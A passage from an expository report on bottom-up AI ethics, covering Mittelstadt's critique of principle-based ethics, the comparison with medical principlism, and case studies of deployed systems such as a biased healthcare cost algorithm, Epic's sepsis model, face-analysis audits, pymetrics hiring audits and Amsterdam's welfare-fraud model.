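# Bottom-up AI ethics: case studies of production AI systems and outside researchers' access to commercial development

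## What is bottom-up AI ethics, and why was it proposed?

Bottom-up AI ethics develops ethical standards for artificial intelligence by studying particular AI systems in use. A researcher might study how one bank's loan model affects applicants and why its developers built it as they did, then ask what anyone building a similar model should do differently. Most AI ethics has instead taken a top-down approach, in which a government, a company or a panel of experts agrees on general principles such as fairness and transparency, and developers then try to apply them to every system they build.

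Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued for bottom-up work in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He wanted to keep the principles, but he thought that nobody would know what they required until someone studied real systems, and that companies were building most of those systems in private.

In this report, a production AI system is one in use by a company, its customers or the public, rather than a laboratory prototype. The development setting is the people, code, data, meetings and decisions through which a company builds and runs such a system. An outside researcher studies a company's AI without working for the company or taking its direction, and may be an academic, a journalist or an evaluation organisation. "Bottom-up" also has an older meaning in machine ethics, where it describes machines that learn moral judgement from labelled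 examples. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) surveys this approach, and the Delphi system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) uses it.

### Four principles from medicine

The top-down approach has a model in medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed that doctors and ethics committees reason from four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Philosophers call this approach principlism. Each principle holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one. Applying them therefore requires specification, which means turning a principle into a requirement definite enough to act on, and balancing one principle against another. For example, if parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs, a doctor or ethics committee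 has to specify what respect for autonomy requires when the patient is too young to decide, and then weigh that requirement against the good the transfusion would do.

The four principles are appealing partly because people can use them without first agreeing on a moral theory. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian can both accept them, each for their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* places principlism between grand moral theory and casuistry, the practice of reasoning from one case to another.

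AI ethics quickly took up something similar. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Mittelstadt took his figure of "at least 84" initiatives from this review. A week after his paper came out, he said in a talk recorded by the University of Oxford that the number had already passed 100.

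In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) compared five sets of principles, including those of the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They fitted all five, with some gaps, under the four medical headings plus a fifth, "explicability", which means that people can understand an AI system and hold someone to account for it. Morley and colleagues still called the consensus fragile, because the documents used different words and had no legal force.

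The larger review, by Jobin and colleagues, gives weaker evidence of convergence. Justice and fairness appeared in 68 of the 84 documents and non-maleficence in 60, but beneficence appeared in only 41 and freedom or autonomy in 34. Transparency, which is not on the medical list, was the most common principle, appearing in 73. The totals also depend on generous grouping, since Jobin and colleagues counted a document that mentioned "security" or "prevention" towards non-maleficence. Mittelstadt was right to write that AI ethics had "seemingly" converged. He argued that when so many parties with different interests look for common ground, they can agree only on abstract principles, worded too vaguely to exclude anyone.

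### What agreement on fairness leaves open

Courts in the United States have used a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes a dispute over the tool. Critics correctly found that Black defendants were more likely to get a wrongly high rating and white defendants a wrongly low one. Other analysts replied, also correctly, that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

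Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose a tool labels people high-risk or low-risk, and in both group A and group B, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do. The tool labels 75 of every 100 people in group A high-risk, and 25 of every 100 in group B. In group A, 50 of every 100 people never reoffend, and 30 of those 50 are labelled high-risk. In group B, 70 of every 100 never reoffend, and 10 of those 70 are labelled high-risk. So someone who never reoffends has a 60% chance of being labelled high-risk in group A and about a 14% chance in group B, even though each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups.

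The conflict arises because the groups reoffend at different overall rates, 50% and 30% in this example. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that no scoring method can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal overall rates. The conditions are calibration, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

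*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) later found that designers have some flexibility. A tool like COMPAS produces both a score and a classification, and its designers can keep the score calibrated while equalising error rates in the classification. They must then choose which output should meet which standard of fairness. A company that has committed to "fairness" has not yet made that choice. Mittelstadt called such words essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people understand them differently and the differences become clear only when somebody has to build something.

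### What medicine had that AI development lacked

Doctors also disagree about what "harm" or "health" means. Mittelstadt argued that principles influence medicine because the profession supports them, and he named four supports that AI development lacked.

Mittelstadt began with common aims and fiduciary duties. A doctor and a patient basically both want the patient to get better, and law and professional codes turn that shared aim into a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The maker of a sentencing tool owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the defendant is not its customer. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits. He answered that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding the patient's interests, and that AI had no equivalent regulation covering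 the whole field.

Commercial pressure does not seem to have eased since. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argued that competition takes authority away from ethics reviews even where the review bodies still exist. But the comparison relies on public documents and reports, which are poor evidence of how the companies made any particular decision.

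Developers who do share an aim may still disagree about ethics. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI for use against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. All of them worked against exploitation, but their professions and institutions led them to different views of which problems were ethical ones and what to do about them. One possible source of disagreement is that some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that Mittelstadt put too much weight on common aims, and that people who share an aim may still need to work through cases together.

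The contrast with medicine has held up better on professional history. Medicine's norms were shaped by its scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee Syphilis Study. The American Medical Association's code was paternalist when it began in 1847 and only slowly incorporated patient autonomy. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never learn how their design decisions affected people. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, in which respondents widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few of the practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

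Medicine also has methods for turning principles into rules and revising the rules when they fail, including ethics committees, licensing boards and peer review. Mittelstadt noted that clinicians seldom cite principles in daily decisions and more often reason from precedents in similar cases. He also pointed out that agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it, so each more specific rule needs its own justification. For example, everyone may agree that privacy matters, but that does not justify deleting voice recordings after 30 days instead of 90.

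Companies have tried to fill this gap. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes AI developers' programmes for "responsible AI" or "AI safety", which include risk management, benchmarks and incident reporting, but still finds a lasting distance between principle and practice. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) reports that defence organisations have begun to publish guidance on implementing their principles. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) finds that software engineers generally know the principles but have trouble applying them, and have no rule for deciding which takes priority when principles conflict. Many methods now exist, but they still have little record of working in real commercial development, which Mittelstadt had asked for.

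The last of the four supports is accountability, where AI has changed most. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise, but in 2019 a software engineer expelled by the Association for Computing Machinery could go on working as before. Mittelstadt cited an experiment in which the association's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' and students' decisions, and a meta-analysis in which codes affected behaviour only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. He thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term.

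The European Union adopted its AI Act five years later. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) traces the Act back to the early principles, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles notes that the Act refers to the European Commission's ethics guidelines. Mittelstadt had written that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and data subjects. The Act meets a good part of that test because it is binding law with roots in the principles. However, it does not oblige developers to put users first as doctors must put patients first, and it does not make AI development a licensed profession. Legal accountability has therefore grown, while the other three contrasts have changed little.

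The premise that principles work in medicine also needs checking. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) asked 94 first-year psychology students to judge four medical dilemmas and then to weigh medical principles against one another. They gave non-maleficence the most weight, but this preference did not predict their judgements. Because the participants were students, the result is weak evidence about doctors. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues on philosophical grounds that principlism cannot solve specification and balancing without a theory of what is good for people. If these criticisms are right, medicine's institutions deserve much of the credit that its principles get. That would strengthen Mittelstadt's warning to AI ethics, which copied the principles without the institutions.

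### The case for principles

Defenders of principles accept that "be fair" tells an engineer very little, just as "do no harm" gives a surgeon no instructions. They reply that principles also shape what the members of a profession notice and what they would be ashamed to do. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of respect for autonomy, though vague, helped to change that. This kind of culture matters because no rulebook covers every decision, and because people follow a rule more faithfully when they believe in its purpose. For example, a doctor who cares about autonomy makes sure that the patient understands the options instead of just getting a signature on the consent form.

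Ethical principles also have more modest uses. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's own auditors treat its published principles as a "North Star" and check each model against them before release. Morley and colleagues say a shared list of principles gives people a benchmark for stating expectations and judging results.

The argument from culture, a claim about how people behave, is the strongest of these. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited supports it only in part, since codes made a difference where organisations enforced them. Defenders can accept that finding because they want principles alongside binding rules. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. They disagree about whether a principle can change habits inside a company whose incentives work against it, and nobody can find that out by reading the company's list of principles.

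### What Mittelstadt recommended

Mittelstadt closed with five recommendations. Among them, he asked AI ethics initiatives to say how they expect to have an effect and who will check. He suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition. He also wanted people to scrutinise organisations and their business models as well as individual engineers, and to treat ethics as a continuing process that no technical fix will finish.

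His second recommendation is to support bottom-up AI ethics in the private sector. He reasoned that because so many different technologies are called AI, general approaches "must be complemented by bottom-up case studies of production AI systems". People would assess local practices together to "specify principles and define precedents". A precedent is a judgement about one case that counts as a reason for judging similar later cases the same way. New cases would take the field beyond its few familiar examples and produce sector-specific guidelines, technical solutions, and a body of evidence about the harm that production systems do. To do this work, researchers from several disciplines would need more support and more access to development settings, especially commercial ones "currently closed to external scrutiny".

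He was asking for more than better fairness metrics. Much of the bottom-up work he saw in 2019 looked for technical measures of ethical concepts that can be quantified, and most of it took place in universities. In *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2021), Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, two of whom were at the bank J.P. Morgan, explain what such work misses. In a company, a model is usually one component of a larger process in which people make the final decision. Data may come from brokers and be of doubtful quality. Design details circulate on a need-to-know basis, so most staff see only part of the system. A metric that a university team computes on a public dataset captures none of this.

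Amsterdam had a similar experience with a model for detecting welfare fraud. The city revised the model after tests showed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a real-world pilot. The city then scrapped the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

However, the problems Mittelstadt identified also make his own remedy hard to carry out. Precedents guide doctors because hospitals, boards and courts preserve them and can penalise those who ignore them, but he had just argued that AI development has few such bodies. A company that owes its first duty to shareholders also has little reason to let a critic observe its work. He did not explain who would keep the precedents or why companies would give critics access.

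## What have case studies of deployed AI systems found?

Outside researchers have studied deployed AI systems in several ways, only some of which require the company's help. What they learned depended heavily on the kind of access they had. Two teams used the records of hospitals that had bought a system. A third sent photographs to companies' face-analysis products and counted the mistakes. A fourth signed a contract with the company it studied, and a group of journalists asked the city of Amsterdam for its files.

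### Records held by a customer

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores patients to identify those who should benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these products. The researchers had no contact with its maker until they had finished. A large academic hospital that used the product already held the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and medical records showing how ill each patient turned out to be. The data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015.

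The system automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

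The developers had kept race out of the software's inputs. The trouble came from what they had trained it to predict. They needed a number to stand for a patient's need for care, and they chose the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy target, meaning a quantity that a model predicts because developers can measure it, in place of the thing they actually care about. It looked like a sensible choice, since sicker patients usually cost more. It disadvantaged Black patients in four steps:

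1. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients.
2. The model learned to predict costs, and did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.
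3. A Black patient and a white patient with the same expected costs therefore got the same score, although the Black patient was on average sicker.
4. The hospital treated the score as a measure of need, so healthier white patients took places that sicker Black patients would otherwise have had.

The software was well calibrated for cost, which was its target, but badly calibrated for illness, so anyone who checked it only against cost would have passed it.

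The team also used the hospital's data to test this explanation by training three models of its own that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors, who had the final say on most patients, made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

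When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on the company's data, so it does not show what happened to patients afterwards. The researchers and the company then began an unpaid collaboration to build a better version into a later release.

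The maker was not unusual, since an actuaries' review of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind had judged them all by how well they predicted cost. The same mistake can occur outside medicine, where a policing model may predict recorded crime and a hiring model may predict supervisors' ratings. The case is therefore a promising precedent for those systems too.

A hospital's records can also show whether a product works as well as its seller says. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The usual measure of such a model's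 accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold that Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays in which the patient had sepsis. But it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

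*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the same model at different hospitals. At least one test therefore reached Epic's best figure. Part of the spread may come from method, because some evaluators judge a patient's highest score during the stay and others judge every prediction. Still, a range this wide makes the vendor's figure nearly useless to a hospital deciding whether to switch the model on.

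Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, which came out in November 2022 and learns from each hospital's own patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version performs better, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Most of the earlier criticism about accuracy no longer applies, but false alarms remain common and results still vary considerably between institutions. The same study advises every hospital to test the model locally before relying on it, and notes that hospitals often install such tools without local testing.

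### Testing from outside

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. They then sent the photographs to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. They did this without customer records or an agreement with anyone. Their access was black-box, meaning they could only send inputs and see outputs.

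The products did fairly well on average, with errors on 6% to 12% of the faces. But the error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men at all three companies and about 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women. Testing by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem, because the error rate was highest for people who were both female and darker-skinned.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products after the first study was published. They also tested products from two companies that study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first study had released updates within seven months.

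| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Public embarrassment probably worked, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had tested those two in the first round, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The follow-up also used the same photographs, and a company that knows which test it failed can improve more on that test than on faces in general. Even so, drops of 18 to 30 percentage points in a few months are hard to explain by routine maintenance.

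Some companies have since withdrawn software that guesses gender from faces. IBM said in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features that inferred gender and age. The more lasting lesson is that developers should report errors for combinations of groups as well as for each group separately. The study could not establish why the products failed. A likely cause is that the training data included too few dark-skinned women, but outsiders who see only a product's outputs cannot check this.

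### An audit by contract

The American start-up pymetrics screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it builds a model that compares applicants with employees who already do the job well. The company marketed itself as fair, and its chief executive, Frida Polli, told Fortune (2019) that an outside audit was coming and that the results should be public by summer 2020.

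The audit concerned the four-fifths rule, a guideline American regulators use to spot possible discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. For example, if a model recommends 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.76, so the model fails. Polli herself called the rule a "minimum standard".

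*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes what it calls a cooperative audit of pymetrics. The company gave a team from Northeastern University its source code, internal documents and eight of the working files in which its data scientists build models. One file was blank, six came from recent clients, and the eighth came with its full underlying data. pymetrics itself randomly selected five of the client files. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned to run.

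The pymetrics auditors asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used race or gender as inputs, and whether the handling of missing data distorted the results. They also asked whether a dishonest client or human error could get a biased model past the checks. To test for dishonest clients, they fed the system manipulated data about existing employees. The software either still produced a compliant model or its checks blocked the noncompliant one. The software did not prevent a data scientist at the company from uploading a model without testing it for bias. To guard against such errors, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

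Some demographic groups skipped more of the games than others, and pymetrics filled in the missing data with the middle value for all players, which might misrepresent some groups. The team tried other ways of filling in the data and found no substantial effect on compliance, and pymetrics passed.

Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* with pymetrics is public, which is unusual. It sets a price of $104,465 for the audit. pymetrics could see any publication 30 days in advance and have proprietary information removed, but it could not edit the text or otherwise limit its release. If the audit found problems, pymetrics could start fixing them during those 30 days and have the report mention the fixes. The auditors had to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end and could never use it for anything else, even a continuation of the same project.

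In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the agreement in which he promised not to work for any of pymetrics' competitors. The contract scheduled the last third of the payment for up to 30 days after the research ended, but the auditors say they received all the money before they delivered their findings. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, redacted the section on how pymetrics trained its models at the company's request. The conference paper includes a version of that section without the trade secrets.

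Critics objected mainly to what the contract excluded. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not assess whether the games predict job performance, saying that as computer scientists they could not judge it. Ryan Carrier, who runs an organisation that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew (2022) that without common standards, reports such as those from pymetrics were "a consulting gig" and not audits. Four of the conference paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

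Carrier's phrase is too harsh, because the audit team kept its tests secret from pymetrics and published its contract. But pymetrics had every reason to expect to pass the audit. The team checked that the code did what the company's documents described, before any model was used on real applicants. It did not examine the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

Five years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) did examine real applicants, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics provided the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

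Across all applications combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That ratio of 0.90 looked acceptable, and pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reached a similar conclusion from pooled figures. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still show equal rates overall.

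When the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants fell below the four-fifths line by a statistically significant margin. Those positions had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group in the affected positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. These are probably underestimates, because roughly 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few who did.

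The same data showed that rejections were correlated across employers, which no study of a single employer could find. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who applied to several of its clients in that period was judged on the same results each time. The average position rejected about 42% of applications. If four such positions decided independently, roughly 3% of people would be rejected by all four, but among people who applied to four positions, 10% were. At the researchers' request, the company also ran its models on a random sample of past applicants, and every applicant would have passed at least one. An applicant would need to try about 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

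The two studies are compatible because Wilson and colleagues tested the models' fairness on a balanced set of past players, while each real position attracts its own mix of applicants. They had accepted that limit because pymetrics said it retested models in use and replaced any that failed. The later figures give reason to doubt that those checks caught every case. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Later audits should test each position separately, on the people who applied for it.

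### A city that opened its files

Because Smart Check, the welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam built and then scrapped, was a public project, outsiders could request its records. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request for the model's documents, code and data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts the journalists' surprise when the city complied at once, after they had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. They worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and published in 2025.

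The model gave each new welfare application a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and sent those with high scores to an investigator. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more real errors, and it tested for bias before using the model on anyone. The results for the first version show how much depends on the measure:

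| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The COMPAS dispute arose from the same conflict between measures, in a different country and a different service. Amsterdam had to pick one measure and chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Outsiders rarely get to read a company's reasons for such a choice.

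To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for applications that had been in order. The difference between the groups nearly disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assessed applications better than staff did.

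The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. Its bias had also reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A plausible reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold. Nobody has fully explained the reversal in bias. The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023.

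The journalists also found that parents were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, which the city had never checked. The correction for nationality had made this worse.

Some of the strongest objections were about whether a system was justified at all, whatever its error rate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in 2022 to drop its welfare AI experiment. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables at the council's request but went ahead. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Applications then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions, by the city's own analysis,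 were biased against women and Dutch nationals. One of the project's data scientists considered this an evasion, and he had a point, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers without a remedy for the bias it had measured.

Openness had limits here too. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals that they had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the conclusions. Public ownership also does not guarantee openness or care. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Still, a journalist can send Rotterdam a records request and go to court over it, while Epic and pymetrics have no duty to answer one.

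### What each way in could reveal

| Way in | What researchers could establish | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (care programme, sepsis) | Effects on real patients; in the care study, also the cause | The developers' discussions; results at other hospitals |
| Testing from outside (face analysis) | Unequal error rates, compared across companies | Causes; effects on the people whose faces customers analysed |
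| Contract and source code (pymetrics, 2020) | Whether the company followed its own procedure | Results for real applicants; anything the contract excluded |
| Deployment data from the company (pymetrics, 2026) | Results for each position and across employers | Whether the games predict job performance |
| Public records (Amsterdam) | Design choices, reasons, failed versions and live results | Individual records |

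Reading the code was less useful for finding harm than one might expect. The team that found the disparities had records of what happened to applicants, while the team with the most complete view of a company's software passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues also did not need the maker's code, because they could compare what the model predicted with a separate measure of illness. Code is the right evidence for checking whether a company does what it claims to do.

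Permission also affects which companies researchers study. pymetrics had documented its procedures and advertised its fairness, so it had less to fear from an audit than a competitor that had done neither, and its results are weak evidence about the competitor. Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their subjects, so they could compare companies that had not volunteered, though this kind of outside testing may carry legal risks. Researchers who work through a customer, such as a hospital, need the customer's permission but not the vendor's.

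Amsterdam was the only case in which outsiders could follow how decisions were made, including who objected, what the team tried first, and why it preferred one measure of fairness to another. The care-programme study explains how a cost target harmed Black patients. Its researchers could see why a developer might find that target reasonable, but not who chose it or whether anyone at the company had suggested measuring illness instead.

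## What have researchers seen inside companies that build AI?

A researcher would have to ask the developers, or be present for the decision, to learn who chose cost as the target for the care-programme software and whether anyone objected. Social scientists and ethicists have studied other systems by interviewing developers and company ethics staff, watching an AI team at work, and joining industrial projects as advisers.

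### Developers with no ethics requirement

In *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson studied how software projects handle ethics when nobody has made it a requirement. They held eight interviews in Finland with people on three healthcare projects: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool for diagnosis, and a tool for indoor navigation. All three were prototypes, whereas Mittelstadt had production systems in mind.

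None of the teams had discussed how its system might affect people. The diagnostic tool could influence whether someone was diagnosed with a memory illness, and patients could take its test unsupervised. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. The developers counted only physical injury as harm. One person working on the marginalisation tool saw that it might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it".

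The same developers took other duties seriously. They had routines for protecting personal data and catching programming errors, and one reported aiming to write error-free software. The marginalisation team used only algorithms it understood in depth, because the project required it. The other two teams had no such requirement and relied on outside components whose workings they could not see. In these projects, developers dealt with an ethical issue when it was a formal requirement or their profession already had a routine for it.

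A companion study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), covered six people at five companies, which ranged from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000. All six said that it was useful to take ethics into account but that their development practices did not do so. Part of the problem was the word "ethics", which one chief technology officer avoided because people understand it in their own way and may decide that it has nothing to do with their work. When the interviewers asked about practical matters instead, they found that all five companies were concerned about whether developers could see how their systems worked, although only three had clearly acted on this concern.

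Vakkuri and colleagues also concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethical issues. Their evidence for this is odd, because the development lead at a healthcare company told them the team thought about ethics even less because the rules were already so clear. That may do no harm where the rules are good, but it leaves nobody looking for problems the rules miss. Both studies are small, and neither framework included fairness, so they cannot show whether these developers thought about bias.

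### Ten organisations, 22 interviews

A group that included Bernd Stahl, then at De Montfort University, studied a wider range of organisations. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) reports ten case studies based on 22 interviews at 13 organisations, including city governments, health insurers, telecommunications companies and a large agricultural business. The researchers started with a checklist of 17 possible ethical issues and ended with 26. Privacy was the only one that came up in all ten cases, and some interviewees said the European Union's data protection law had made people more aware of it. Job losses and the malicious use of AI, which academics discuss often, came up much less.

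These counts deserve little weight. The checklist may have prompted some of the answers, and the topics depended on who attended. A lawyer and a compliance officer represented the health insurers, while three other cases had only technical experts. One of the ten cases was an energy company that used no AI.

In the insurance case, the company said it was responsible to the organisation that supplied its data, but not to the people the data described. An Austrian start-up used social media to predict strikes and protests that might delay its customers' supplies. It had a human rights policy because the Austrian government required one for public funding. The predictions could also help someone suppress a protest, so the company turned the policy into a specific rule that no customer could have exclusive access to them unless the purpose was to protect human rights or reduce the risk of suppression.

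Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, also analysed ten case studies. They found that organisations knew the AI ethics debate well and were keen to engage with it, but used only a small share of the remedies that academics had proposed, of which an earlier review had counted 106. Organisations that agree to be interviewed about ethics are likely to be keen on the subject. Their limited use of remedies is more informative, because they had good reason to mention any they used.

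### Ethics staff and their limited authority

Some technology companies now employ people to work on AI ethics. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who did this work in the United States, five of them as contractors or volunteers. The interviews, held between February and July 2023, covered eight companies, five of which had at least 80,000 employees.

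These people could usually measure a problem but had much less power to get it fixed. One team had a fairness measure built into the software its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw it next to the business figures. Getting anyone to act on it was harder. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, an applied scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

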